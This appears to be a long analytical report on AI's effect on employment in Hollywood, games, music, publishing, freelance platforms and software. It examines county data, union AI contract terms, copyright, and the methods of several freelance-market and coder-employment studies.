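Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every part of digital media is losing jobs while in-person entertainment grows. But the same split would appear if audiences had moved from television to social media and kept going to concerts. Media companies are also secretive about AI, so it could account for more of the job loss than is publicly known. In late June 2026, almost 30 of the 250 vacancies at the main Hollywood studios were related to AI, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation cited in *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood mientras la industria la rechaza* (Bahamonde, 2026).

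### Why Hollywood was already shrinking

Film and television employment in Los Angeles peaked in late 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared, but comparing employment before and after that date can't isolate the effect of AI. Streaming companies had started to retreat from a boom in new shows earlier that year, as Meredith Stiehm, president of the Writers Guild of America West, noted in a 2024 story carried by Michigan Public. Writers then went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, and actors struck too. The strikes halted production, but they alone don't explain why employment was still so low in 2025.

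Los Angeles County's film and television industry averaged 92,454 payroll jobs in 2025, 36.3 per cent below the 2022 peak and 21.3 per cent below 2019, according to a county analysis described in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026). These percentages imply about 117,500 jobs in 2019 and 145,100 at the peak. The industry therefore gained roughly 27,700 jobs between 2019 and 2022 and then lost 52,700 by 2025, so a little over half of the loss reversed the earlier gain.

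Much of the remaining work went elsewhere. The county's analysts attribute more than three-quarters of the decline in theatrical film production to lost market share. An AI tool that replaced crew members would reduce the crew on each film, but it wouldn't obviously move the film elsewhere. Nationally, too, the share of major studios' film cast and crew who worked on films shot at least partly in the United States fell from 72 to 43 per cent, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink*. Hollywood unions commissioned the underlying report and want the government to act, but their explanation agrees with the county's.

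Television production in Los Angeles fell 65 per cent, from 18,560 location days in 2021 to 6,582 in 2025, KFGO reports. Luminate (2026) reports that total shooting days rose by nearly 11 per cent after California expanded its film and television tax credit in 2025, but calls the credit's effects "still hazy". If AI had caused most of the decline, a tax credit would be unlikely to reverse it.

Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) goes further and concludes that AI isn't responsible for the decline in California's creative employment, which fell by about 114,000 jobs between late 2022 and 2025. Part of the argument relies on shift-share analysis, which divides a region's job losses into parts due to the national economy, the industry nationwide and the region itself. Half of the loss came from the industry's national decline, and the other half, about 57,000 jobs, came from California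 doing worse than the rest of the country. If Californian firms had cut jobs by adopting AI faster than firms elsewhere, the state should have fallen furthest behind in the sectors most exposed to AI, but it didn't.

This is a good answer to one version of the AI explanation, but it does little to explain the first half of the loss. If AI had removed the same percentage of creative jobs in every state, shift-share analysis would count that loss as an industry trend.

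Otis College also found that employment in the quarter of creative occupations most exposed to AI grew faster than in the rest of California's economy. Writers, artists and software developers all gained jobs, while actors and dancers, whose work is less exposed, lost them. That is what one would expect if the main problem were a shortage of productions. However, employment in a broad group such as "artists" can grow even while illustrators lose jobs. In more than 20 interviews, nobody said AI had replaced a whole role, but the interviews may not have included people who had already left the industry.

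### Games, music and publishing

In games, heavy layoffs and heavy use of AI came at about the same time. By late 2023, nearly 90 per cent of games companies were using generative AI or preparing to, according to a survey in CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (2024). In January 2024, Riot Games cut 530 jobs, about 11 per cent of its staff. But Riot said it had lost focus. Many studios had also expanded when people played more during the pandemic, and that demand didn't last. Some studios also refuse to use AI. An art director told Otis College that their studio bans it because fans object "pretty aggressively", and added that it isn't efficient enough at drawing two-dimensional art.

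Official American job figures are almost useless for music because they combine it with film. The two industries together lost 3,600 jobs in June 2026 (Manfredi, 2026, *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June*). CVL Economics counted only 21,300 payroll jobs in music and sound recording in 2023, less than 4 per cent of the combined total, so music could lose a tenth of its jobs and the combined figure would barely change. Payroll data also leave out most working musicians.

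Musicians' income from recordings had collapsed long before AI. Politano describes how illegal file-sharing after 2000 weakened labels' power to charge for songs, until a month of unlimited streaming cost as much as one album had. Musicians came to depend more on concerts. AI can fill streaming services with cheap songs, but a band that earns most of its money on tour has less to lose than a composer who sells background music for advertisements.

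In publishing, newspapers and magazines have been cutting staff for decades, and surveys of authors in Britain and the United States recorded falling incomes well before ChatGPT. In the American census survey that Otis College cites, 46 per cent of publishing firms used AI, the highest rate of any industry it lists. But the government's publishing category includes software publishers, which use AI especially heavily, so the figure doesn't show that nearly half of book publishers use it. Firms that do use AI may use it only for marketing or billing.

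### The forecast of 203,800 disrupted jobs

In January 2024, CVL Economics published the best-known forecast of AI's effect on Hollywood, predicting that generative AI would disrupt 203,800 American entertainment jobs by 2026. The Animation Guild and the Concept Art Association were among the groups that commissioned the study (Los Angeles Times, 2024). CVL Economics surveyed 300 executives and managers in late 2023 and combined their expectations with measures of exposure to AI.

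| Industry | Jobs in 2023 | Jobs disrupted by 2026 (forecast) | Share of jobs | Firms using or preparing to use AI in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, television and animation | 555,000 | 118,500 | 21.4% | 68.7% |
| Games | 390,500 | 52,400 | 13.4% | 86.7% |
| Music and sound recording | 21,300 | 1,800 | 8.4% | 53.3% |

The loss of more than 100,000 film and television jobs does not show that the forecast came true. The forecast counts a job as disrupted if AI consolidates, replaces or eliminates a significant number of its tasks, so a sound editor who keeps her job but lets software clean up the dialogue could count. The losses also began in 2022, before the forecast period, and had the other causes described above. CVL Economics itself helped produce the county analysis that attributes most of the decline in film production to lost market share.

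Job counts can't really show whether the forecast was right, because it included no estimate of how many people would be out of work. The survey answers are also hard to reconcile. Three-quarters of respondents said AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or merge jobs in their division, yet only a quarter of firms had an AI programme in place. Some managers may have counted cuts they expected to make, or cuts that AI made easier to justify.

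### Who is most exposed within a team?

Managers expected AI to have the largest effects on people who work on sound and images after the main creative decisions are made. About a third of film and television leaders in CVL Economics' survey predicted that AI would displace sound editors and 3D modellers within three years, while about 15 per cent predicted this for storyboard artists, illustrators and animators. In games, 40 per cent expected AI to play a larger role in concept art (the early drawings that set how characters and places look), and a third expected it to displace software developers.

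Post-production is vulnerable because AI does best at laborious tasks with an obvious right answer, according to Otis College's interviews. Examples include removing a stunt performer's wire from a shot, cataloguing footage, and tracing a moving figure frame by frame so that editors can separate it from the background. Deciding how a scene should look is harder to automate because it depends on taste. Assistants do much of the tracing and cataloguing, so automating these tasks could remove their training along with their work. CVL Economics also expected losses to concentrate in entry-level jobs and warned of a later shortage of qualified senior people.

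The evidence above describes tasks and expectations, not measured job losses. Television writing has better data because the Writers Guild of America (WGA) counts jobs on the series it covers by level, from staff writers, the most junior, to showrunners, who run the series.

| Level | 2018–19 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | Change from 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 795 | 824 | 446 | −46% |
| Middle | 708 | 720 | 421 | −42% |
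| Upper | 1,508 | 1,594 | 952 | −40% |
| All | 3,011 | 3,138 | 1,819 | −42% |

Senior writers lost two-fifths of their jobs in a year, and junior writers did slightly worse. Seniority gave little protection when a studio cancelled a whole series. The strike shortened the 2023–24 season, so the drop overstates the lasting damage. Even so, 27 per cent fewer members of the western guild reported any earnings in 2025 than at the 2022 peak, according to WorldPing's *TV & Film Scribes Aren't Spinning A Tale This Time*.

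Nearly all of the decline in writing jobs between 2022–23 and 2023–24 came from a fall in the number of series, from 362 to 228. If AI had been replacing writers, one would expect each series to employ fewer of them. The average did fall, from 8.7 writing jobs per series to 8.0, but it had already been 7.9 in 2019–20.

Screenwriters for films come closer to the pattern. Between the first nine months of 2022 and the same months of 2024, the number working fell by 15 per cent but their total earnings fell by only 6 per cent, while the number of films released hardly changed. Average earnings rose by about 10 per cent, from roughly $183,000 to $202,000, while consumer prices rose by about 7 per cent. The share of screen employment held by writers aged 55 and over rose from 16.1 per cent in 2020 to 21.6 per cent in 2024, according to the WGA (2025). AI is a doubtful cause, because studios can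 also save money by commissioning fewer scripts from less established writers.

Otis College reports that across California's creative economy, the number of creative professionals grew and wages rose sharply while total employment fell, as employers cut support roles. That also looks a little like the pattern, but support staff aren't the same as junior artists, and their departure may account for some of the rise in wages.

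### How the writers' contract removes the discount

*Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) explains that during the 2023 negotiations, writers feared studios would generate scripts with AI and hire people only to revise them. This would have resembled post-editing in translation. Revision pays much less than original writing.

The contract prevents it by not counting AI as a writer. Suppose a first screenplay costs a studio $100,000 and a rewrite costs $40,000. Without the rule, a studio could generate a draft with AI and save $60,000 by calling the human work a rewrite. Under the rule, the writer who receives the AI draft counts as the first writer, so the studio still owes $100,000. Translators have no contract that requires post-editing to be paid at translation rates.

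A studio must tell writers if any material it gives them comes from AI, and it can't require them to use AI software, according to the November 2026 version of the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*. Writers may use AI themselves if the company agrees. The current contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, keeps these rules and adds little. Companies must notify the WGA if they license scripts to train commercial AI systems, and the WGA can then ask to discuss payment, but it isn't guaranteed a share of the money.

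The contract does not oblige a studio to commission a script. If AI lets one writer finish in half the time, the studio might also hire fewer writers without breaking the contract.

### How actors' consent and pay work

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, distinguishes a digital replica, which copies a particular person's voice or appearance, from a synthetic performer, which AI generates without copying anyone. Under terms won in 2023, an employer owns the replica it makes during a production but can't use it without the actor's consent and, in most cases, further payment. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) confirms that this covers voices too. Requiring consent gives actors limited protection, because a producer can refuse to hire an actor who won't agree to a replica, as SAG-AFTRA tells its members. Stars can probably negotiate over this, but unknown actors may have to accept a replica.

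SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract with the studios requires producers to have a business reason before they scan an actor and bans them from using replicas to replace strikers, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios*.

The contract discourages producers from using synthetic performers to save money by making the process slow and uncertain. A producer who wants one in a role that a person could play must notify the union, bargain with it, and show that the synthetic performer would bring "significant additional value" compared with both a human actor and a replica of one. If the two sides can't agree, the union can take the case to arbitration and seek more than a human actor would have earned. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month, which is a long delay for a production with a studio booked.

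The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. The uncertainty may deter producers at first, but a few arbitration rulings in their favour could turn the rule into a formality. Studios rejected a simpler proposal that would have made producers pay into a fund whatever a human would have earned. It was nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Actors have given up the right to strike over AI until 2030, according to RedShark News.

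*AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, by the employers' law firm Jackson Lewis, describes 2026 terms for directors that strengthen their authority over AI-generated footage and create an employer-funded training programme. Voice actors, who work under several contracts, have less uniform protection. In the March 2025 video game negotiations, their union wanted its AI terms to cover new uses of old recordings (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). Without such a term, a game company might build a replica of an actor from lines recorded years ago.

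### What copyright protects

American copyright law requires a human author. If a studio has AI generate a cartoon character with no creative contribution from a person, nobody owns the copyright, and a rival can put the character on T-shirts or in another film. Studios that make their money from sequels, toys and licences therefore have a reason to pay people to create whatever they most need to own.

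Copyright gives creative workers only limited protection from AI. A person who substantially reworks AI material can hold copyright in that contribution, so the law might preserve one artist's job on a team that used to have five. A studio can also use AI for tasks such as wire removal without risking its rights in the film. A client who needs a product manual rarely cares whether a competitor copies it. Copyright therefore tends to protect lead artists and named authors much more than the people who carry out their designs.

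AI use is harder to measure when people hide it. Politano thinks companies do so partly to preserve the legal basis for their copyrights. Otis College found that workers also hide their use, because they fear they could lose their jobs if they admit it.

### Did these protections save jobs?

No direct evidence shows that the union protections reduced job losses. Television writing jobs and the number of working screenwriters both fell after the 2023 contract. *Sean Astin Responds to SAG Actors' Outcry Over Health Insurance* (Fuster, 2026) reports that in October 2026, many actors were struggling to qualify for health insurance as job opportunities declined. These declines don't prove that the protections failed, since the losses might have been worse without them. A fair test would need to compare similar union and non-union productions before and after the terms took effect.

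The terms on synthetic performers can't have saved many acting jobs yet, since two studio sources told TheWrap that using them was still hypothetical. The writers' contract probably has protected pay, because it removes the discount that made post-editing so damaging for translators. But a contract with a Hollywood studio does little for American crew members when a production moves abroad.

Most software developers lack even these protections. Few have a union contract that covers AI. An employer can require them to use AI, train a model on code they wrote for the company, and reassign them from writing code to checking it without owing them a separate fee. They also have no general right to employer-funded retraining, which directors now have.

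Copyright also does less to slow the adoption of AI in software. A company that runs its product on its own servers can keep the code secret, so it depends less on copyright to stop competitors from copying it. Its customers usually can't tell whether a person wrote the code, and they have little reason to object if it works. Otis College found that developers, especially freelancers and those in small firms, have rebuilt their work around AI more readily than animators, because clients judge developers on what they deliver and animators partly on originality.

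## What do freelance platforms show when translation, creative work and coding are compared?

Translators, film crews and programmers work under such different contracts that it is hard to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the contract. On a freelance platform they sell their work under the same rules, so researchers can compare them more directly. Most platform studies that include software use data from 2022 and 2023, when AI could write short pieces of code but couldn't carry out a whole programming task. These studies show how the fields differed in ChatGPT's first year, but not how coding agents have affected work since then.

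The findings conflict on whether coders gained or lost work. Qiao and colleagues found that web developers accepted more jobs after ChatGPT's release, while Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, found that clients posted about a fifth fewer jobs in writing and coding.

### Thirteen markets on one platform

Qiao and colleagues used freelancers' work histories to count the jobs each person accepted per month from May 2022 to October 2023. They left out November and December 2022 because of the holidays and possible early reactions to ChatGPT. Their comparison group was freelancers in construction design, where ChatGPT could do very little. They matched each translator or web developer with a construction designer who had similar experience, prices and ratings.

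Relative to the construction designers, translators accepted 9.0 per cent fewer jobs after ChatGPT's release and earned 29.7 per cent less. Web developers accepted 6.4 per cent more jobs and earned 66.5 per cent more. Qiao and colleagues repeated the analysis for 11 other markets. The table shows all their estimates, converted to percentages in the same way. The last column gives the further change in jobs after OpenAI released a better model, GPT-4, in March 2023.

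| Market | Jobs | Earnings | Further change in jobs after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | −9% | −30% | −2% |
| Business writing | −8% | −32% | −4% |
| Language tutoring and interpreting | −7% | −15% | −4% |
| Information security | +6% | +34% | −6% |
| Web development | +6% | +67% | 0% |
| Financial planning | +8% | +53% | −3% |
| Game development | +10% | +76% | +3% |
| Community management | +10% | +96% | −2% |
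| Project management | +11% | +100% | +3% |
| Contract law | +13% | +67% | −1% |
| Data management | +17% | +145% | +4% |
| Marketing strategy | +21% | +249% | +8% |
| Photography | +24% | +177% | +10% |

American web developers gained more than those elsewhere, perhaps because they had better access to ChatGPT. Translators lost about as much wherever they lived.

### Can the percentages be right?

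According to these estimates, photographers' earnings nearly tripled and marketing freelancers' more than tripled. ChatGPT can't plausibly have done that.

Part of the problem is that in about 80 per cent of the monthly records, the freelancer accepted no job in their main field. Qiao and colleagues analysed logarithms but kept these months in the data. Zero has no logarithm, so they presumably added one to each figure first. So many zeros make the percentages unreliable, as in Hui and colleagues' study of Upwork.

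Suppose that 19 out of 100 translators get one $300 job each in a typical month, and that only 13 do after ChatGPT's release. Jobs and earnings have both fallen by 32 per cent, but the method would report something else:

| What the researcher measures | True change | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | −32% | −4% |
| Earnings in dollars | −32% | −29% |
| Earnings in cents | −32% | −46% |

So the reported 9.0 per cent fall in translators' jobs is probably much too small. The earnings estimate may be roughly right, but only by luck, since it would change if the platform recorded pay in another unit. Nor does the much larger fall in earnings than in jobs show that pay per job collapsed, since every job in the example still pays $300.

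Qiao and colleagues also measured the share of a freelancer's jobs each month that were in their main field, which doesn't require logarithms. They counted months without any jobs as zero. The share fell by 5.7 percentage points for translators, whose average was 16.9 per cent, and rose by 6.4 points for web developers, whose average was 22.1 per cent. This confirms the direction of both results and suggests relative changes of around 30 per cent.

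### Did the comparison group decline?

Zeros don't explain why ten of the 13 markets rose relative to construction design. AI may have helped nearly everyone, though it is hard to see how a text chatbot would get photographers so many more jobs. Construction designers may instead have lost work for reasons unrelated to AI, such as high interest rates holding back building in 2023. That would make every other market look better than it was.

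Web developers' gain was smaller than the gains in eight other markets. If photographers were the comparison group, the same estimates would show web developers' jobs falling by about 14 per cent. Whether the estimates show a gain or a loss therefore depends on the comparison group, though photographers aren't a better choice than the original one.

Qiao and colleagues checked that the groups had moved in parallel before ChatGPT's release, which supports the comparison up to 2022 but can't rule out a construction slump in 2023. When they reweighted the comparison group to track each market more closely, the web developers' gains shrank to about 4 per cent for jobs and 23 per cent for earnings. But this comparison still used construction designers, so a slump would distort it too.

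The estimated difference between translators and web developers is much more reliable, because a decline in construction would raise both estimates by about the same amount. These data are therefore good evidence that translators did worse than web developers in 2023, but weak evidence that web developers gained anything.

### Testing the inflection point

In Qiao and colleagues' model, an occupation that has passed its inflection point never recovers as AI improves. GPT-4 offered a test of this, because under the model some markets might gain from the first ChatGPT and then lose from GPT-4, but none should lose from the first and then gain from the second.

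Work in translation, business writing and language tutoring fell after both releases. In information security, financial planning, community management and contract law, work rose after the first release and fell after the second. In the other six markets, including web development, it rose after both.

This support is weaker than it looks. Only three markets had fallen after the first release, so only those three could have contradicted the prediction by recovering. If each had been equally likely to rise or fall after GPT-4, the chance of all three falling again would have been one in eight. The evidence that markets crossed their inflection point is also weak, because none of the four falls after GPT-4 was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The test depends only on whether each estimate is above or below zero, so a slump in construction could have put the estimates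 for several markets on the wrong side of zero.

The estimate for web development after GPT-4 was almost exactly zero. In the model, this would be expected at the inflection point, but it could also mean that clients and developers had barely changed their habits in the seven months after GPT-4 came out.

### Experienced translators lost more jobs

Qiao and colleagues split freelancers by how many jobs they had accepted before ChatGPT. Accepted jobs fell by about 14 per cent for the more experienced translators and about 4 per cent for the less experienced ones. They suggest that experience may no longer have given translators much advantage, or that experienced translators anticipated trouble and began to leave. The departures are an inference, because the study measured accepted jobs.

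The logarithms could also produce much of this difference. Suppose busy translators go from two jobs a month to one, and less busy translators go from one job every five months to one every ten. Both groups lose half their work, but the method would show a fall of 33 per cent for the busy group and 7 per cent for the other. So the result fits the other evidence that experience didn't protect translators, but it doesn't show that experience made things worse. Among web developers, experience made no clear difference.

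### Why another study found coding in decline

Demirci and colleagues studied 1.4 million jobs that clients posted on an unnamed platform from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Relative to posts for work that relies more on manual skills, posts fell by about 30 per cent for writing, 21 per cent for software and 10 per cent for engineering. They also found a 17 per cent fall in posts for image creation after image generators appeared.

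Two other studies of job posts help to explain the disagreement. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, grouped 1.6 million jobs by the skills clients asked for and compared work closely related to language models with other work. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, took more than three million posts from the Online Labour Index, which has monitored new freelance listings since 2017, and sorted them into 116 clusters of skills. They then used a language model and their own judgement to label each cluster as substitutable by AI, complementary to it or unaffected.

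| Study | What it counts | Compared with | Coding | Writing and translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues | Jobs accepted | Construction design | +6% (web development) | −8% to −9% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Jobs posted | Manual-intensive work | −21% | −30% (writing) |
| Liu and colleagues | Jobs posted | Work less related to language models | About −20% | Not separated from other exposed work |
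| Teutloff and colleagues | Jobs posted | Unaffected skills | Machine learning +24%, AI chatbots +179% | −20% to −50% |

Posts and accepted jobs can move in opposite directions. If clients post 100 jobs and fill 40, then post 80 and fill 43, posts fall by 20 per cent while accepted jobs rise by 7.5 per cent. Qiao and colleagues also followed only freelancers who had accepted a job before November 2022. If clients became warier of newcomers, established developers could have got more work even while the total shrank. Qiao and colleagues did find more filled jobs overall in game development and data management, but they couldn't get complete figures for web development.

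The comparison groups matter at least as much. Teutloff and colleagues found that posts for substitutable skills fell by only 7 per cent, but by 25 per cent relative to unaffected skills, because demand for those had grown. Demand for the comparison group may also have grown in Demirci and colleagues' data, so the 21 per cent relative fall in software posts doesn't mean that clients posted 21 per cent fewer of them.

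The studies may also have used different platforms, and they defined coding differently. Broad categories can hide large changes within them. Teutloff and colleagues found that posts for AI-powered chatbots nearly tripled, while complementary skills as a whole, which included many kinds of programming, didn't change significantly. Another study could put someone building chatbots and someone maintaining simple websites in the same "software" category.

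Together, the studies suggest that writing and translation did worse than most coding in 2023, but they don't suggest that coding was unaffected. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between the fall in programming posts and the fall in other exposed work.

### More competition for coding jobs

Coders also faced new competitors. Liu and colleagues found that bids per job rose in exposed work after ChatGPT's release, and rose more in programming. Freelancers already on the platform had begun to bid for programming work, and the number of new registrants bidding didn't explain the increase. Programming jobs paid about $345 on average, compared with $239 for other work. ChatGPT had made programming easier to enter while demand for some of these freelancers' previous work was falling.

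Liu and colleagues report that more skilled freelancers made this move more often, but they defined skill broadly. One measure counted anyone who had earned money on the platform before ChatGPT as highly skilled, and the other counted anyone with a perfect average rating. These measures separate freelancers with some record of success from those with none, but they don't identify a senior group.

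Teutloff and colleagues study demand for beginners through job posts, in which clients can request an inexperienced freelancer at a low rate, an intermediate one, or an experienced one at a higher rate. In complementary fields, where AI assists people, posts for novices declined. In substitutable fields such as writing, the experience level made little difference, but short jobs of one to three weeks accounted for most of the losses. This suggests that clients first stopped ordering small, self-contained pieces of writing, while in complementary fields they became less interested in cheap beginners. Novices could still apply for jobs aimed at more experienced freelancers, so the posts don't show how many novices lost work.

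### Has freelance coding turned down since?

Teutloff and colleagues' data from the Online Labour Index end in September 2023, more than a year before coding agents arrived. The newest figures come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff at OpenAI and Upwork. Both companies have an interest in showing that freelancers can prosper alongside AI, but the figures are mixed.

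| Type of work | Change in share of Upwork posts, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Mobile app development | +2.27 |
| Video and animation | +1.38 |
| Software testing | +0.58 |
| Art and illustration | −0.14 |
| Graphic and presentation design | −0.14 |
| Scripts and small utilities | −0.35 |
| Content writing | −0.57 |
| Web and mobile design | −0.68 |
| Web development | −1.98 |

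Web development lost more of its share of posts than any other type of work. In Qiao and colleagues' study, web development was the main example of a market still in its honeymoon phase, so their model would predict this fall if coding agents had pushed it past its inflection point. But mobile development gained even more. Clients may have switched from websites to apps, perhaps because AI made apps affordable, and many developers can build both. Coding's total share of posts, counting web development, mobile development, testing and scripts, rose by about half a percentage point.

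A stable share of posts doesn't mean that demand is stable. Chin and colleagues report that content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as all Upwork posts between early 2023 and early 2025, so posts overall were falling too. If that decline continued into 2026, clients may have posted fewer coding jobs even though coding kept its share. Without totals for 2026, these figures don't show whether freelance coding has declined, but they do show that it hasn't shrunk faster than freelance work in general.

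Within coding, the changes fit the idea that AI replaces routine commercial work first, such as small scripts and simple websites, which clients can easily specify and check. But the web development category also includes complicated projects, and Chin and colleagues don't report simple sites separately.

Freelancers seem to do better on jobs that involve AI. Chin and colleagues counted a post as AI-related if it asked for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve AI output. Within the same type of work and month, fixed-price budgets were about 52 per cent higher for these posts than for others. Hourly rates were only about 1.5 per cent higher, but freelancers hired by the hour worked about 41 per cent more hours in their first 90 days. Clients seem to be ordering bigger projects rather than paying more per hour. This could be the productivity effect, or clients with big projects may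 be more likely to mention AI.

### From producing to checking

Job posts don't show what freelancers do once a client has hired them. Rajpal (2026) argues in *From Producing to Validating* that programmers are going through the change that post-editing brought to translators. Clients generate a first version with AI, then hire a freelancer to check and repair it for less than they once paid for original work. Rajpal expects the checking work to disappear too as AI improves, leaving freelancers who have had little practice at their original craft.

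Rajpal's argument is plausible, but its evidence is much stronger for translation than for coding. He draws on unfinished interviews with freelancers, and the coding research he cites shows that developers review more AI-written code, not that they earn less for it. Repairing code can take more expertise than writing it, just as thorough post-editing can take more than translating. The important difference is whether freelance coders can charge for that expertise, and Rajpal has no rates to compare.

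*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) provides some evidence from interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025. Nine worked in software development, and most of the others worked in design, marketing or writing. Three freelancers described AI pushing down prices, and none was a developer. One said designers in his community used to refuse to make a logo for less than five dollars, but some now charge one to three. A marketing freelancer said clients justify lower offers by telling her they could do the work with AI, a claim that can lower the price even if it is wrong.

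Developers described being left with a different kind of work. Faisal Chowdhury, a web developer, told Hasan that clients often build 60 to 70 per cent of a program with AI and then get stuck, and that finishing it takes a fairly senior developer. This is close to the pattern, since the client does the routine part and pays only for the hard part. Chowdhury, who works at a software company, also said junior positions had disappeared, but he meant company jobs, not freelance work. Another web developer said demand for his work was still high.

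Nine developers are far too few to show that coding rates have held up, and 25 of the 30 interviewees were students whom Hasan found through personal networks and Facebook groups. The interviewees may also have been too optimistic about themselves. Sixteen said AI was replacing freelance work, but 11 of those said it was happening to other people, such as beginners or workers in other fields. Hasan describes an "adoption bind" in which each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but clients expect to pay less when everybody works faster.

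### What this says about salaried jobs

A freelance job is often a single task that a client has separated from a larger project, such as writing a script or translating a page. A salaried job usually combines several tasks, and Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* points to the meetings, emails and management that fill much of an employee's time. A fall in freelance posts is therefore a reasonable early warning about particular tasks, but a poor estimate of how many employees will lose their jobs.

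Freelance losses can mean more work for employees. A company that used to hire a freelancer for small scripts may now have a staff programmer write them with AI. Teutloff and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the fall in posts for novices, which is that AI makes companies' own junior staff more productive. In that case, using freelancers' losses to predict what will happen to employees would get the direction wrong.

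On the platform that Liu and colleagues studied, 92 per cent of freelancers came from developing economies, so few of their losses would show up in American employment figures. Effects can also be far smaller on employees than on platform freelancers. In Denmark, the effects on employees were below 1 per cent, according to the research that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed.

Freelance data were most useful in 2023, when employers had hardly had time to react to ChatGPT. Employers have now had four years, so any large effect on salaried coders should be starting to appear in employment figures.

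## What has happened to software employment so far?

The United States had more coders at the start of 2026 than when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but their number was growing much more slowly than before. Crane and Soto tried to separate the slowdown specific to coders from the one that affected everyone in the same industries. They found a coder-specific shortfall of about 3 percentage points a year, or roughly 500,000 jobs in total. Both figures depend heavily on who counts as a coder and on how fast their number would otherwise have grown.

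### Who counts as a coder

Crane and Soto used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that rates the importance of computer programming in each occupation from 1 to 5. They counted an occupation as coding if it scored at least 2.76, which narrowly excludes IT managers, who score 2.75. These occupations employ about 3.7 per cent of American workers, or 5.7 million people. They include computer programmers, web developers and database administrators, but also physicists and some other scientists who write programs.

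O*NET has no programming score for software developers, the largest occupation in the group. The tasks it lists for them are mostly planning, designing and meeting clients, and a score estimated from those tasks was only 2.28. Crane and Soto thought this was misleading because developers in a census survey often described their work as writing code, so they gave developers a score of 4.

### Comparing coders with their industries

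Many coders work in industries that expanded quickly during the pandemic and then cut back. To allow for this, Crane and Soto used a monthly household survey to calculate how coder employment would have grown if coders had kept pace with everyone else in their industries:

expected growth = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Here s is an industry's share of all coders, and g is the growth of that industry's other employment. Suppose 60 per cent of coders work for IT contractors and 40 per cent work for banks. If other employment grows by 2 per cent at the contractors and 5 per cent at the banks, coder employment should grow by 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2 per cent. If coder employment grows by only 1 per cent, employers are shifting away from coders, and the shortfall of 2.2 percentage points is specific to the occupation. A slump that hit everyone at the IT contractors equally would also lower the expected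 growth, so it wouldn't create a shortfall.

| | Coder growth per year before ChatGPT | Coder growth per year after | Change specific to the occupation (points per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 4.9% | 1.0% | −3.2 |
| Industries where over 10% of workers are coders | 6.1% | −0.1% | −3.6 |
| Other industries | 3.9% | 1.9% | −3.0 |

Employment growth fell by about four-fifths in these estimates, though The Decoder reported that it had nearly halved. That is a sharper slowdown than translators had in the decade after Google Translate became a phone app, when their employment growth fell from 9 to 3 per cent a year.

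The figure of 500,000 jobs assumes that 5.735 million coding jobs shrink by 3 per cent a year for three years: 5.735 million × (1 − 0.97³) ≈ 0.5 million. Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs from the economy. Many of the people who would have become coders found other work, and some of it may suit them just as well. AI may also be moving coding into other occupations. A manager who now builds her own software tools with AI doesn't count as a coder, even if a coder would once have built them.

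### How reliable is the estimate?

Occupations with little exposure to AI had no comparable slowdown in the main analysis, so a general cooling of the labour market probably doesn't explain the result. The timing fits an AI effect less clearly. The gap between actual and expected coder employment only became large in mid-2024, which makes sense if employers waited to see how good the tools were. But a formal test for breaks in the trend found one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto suspect that the test failed to separate the effect of the pandemic ending from that of AI, but their data are too noisy to be sure.

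Technology companies also faced higher interest rates in 2022, while advertising revenue fell at Google and Meta and people went back to spending money offline. By 2025, employment in the industries with the most coders was about where their growth before the pandemic would have predicted. The industry comparison should remove most of these effects, but it can't remove the effect of a tax change that made coders in particular more expensive. From 2022, American companies had to spread the tax deduction for research costs, which usually include developers' salaries, over several years. Studies disagree about whether this reduced research spending. Crane and Soto are somewhat reassured by finding a similar shortfall in industries with few coders, where the tax change should have mattered less.

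Offshoring is another possible explanation. If a bank moves its programming team from Ohio to Bangalore and keeps its other American staff, coders' share of its American workforce falls just as it would if AI had replaced them. Crane and Soto tested their method on past occupations and found a large shortfall for data entry clerks from the 1990s, which they think the internet and offshoring may have caused.

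The counterfactual also looks too high. The paper's estimates imply that coder employment would have grown by about 5.2 per cent a year after ChatGPT if coders had kept pace with their industries. But payroll surveys, which are much larger than the household survey, show total employment in the most coder-intensive industries falling by 1 per cent a year. Private employment as a whole grew by only 0.8 per cent. The headline estimate compares the shortfall before and after ChatGPT, so a constant error would cancel out. Still, when Crane and Soto included coders in their industries' growth, the occupation-specific slowdown fell from 3.2 to 2.2 points. A 2.2-point slowdown would amount to about 370,000 jobs over three years.

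The estimate changes even more with the definition of a coder. When Crane and Soto made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant, though nearly all still showed a slowdown. When they kept only the most coding-intensive half, the slowdown shrank to 1.2 points a year. In two versions of that test, coders did significantly better after ChatGPT than before.

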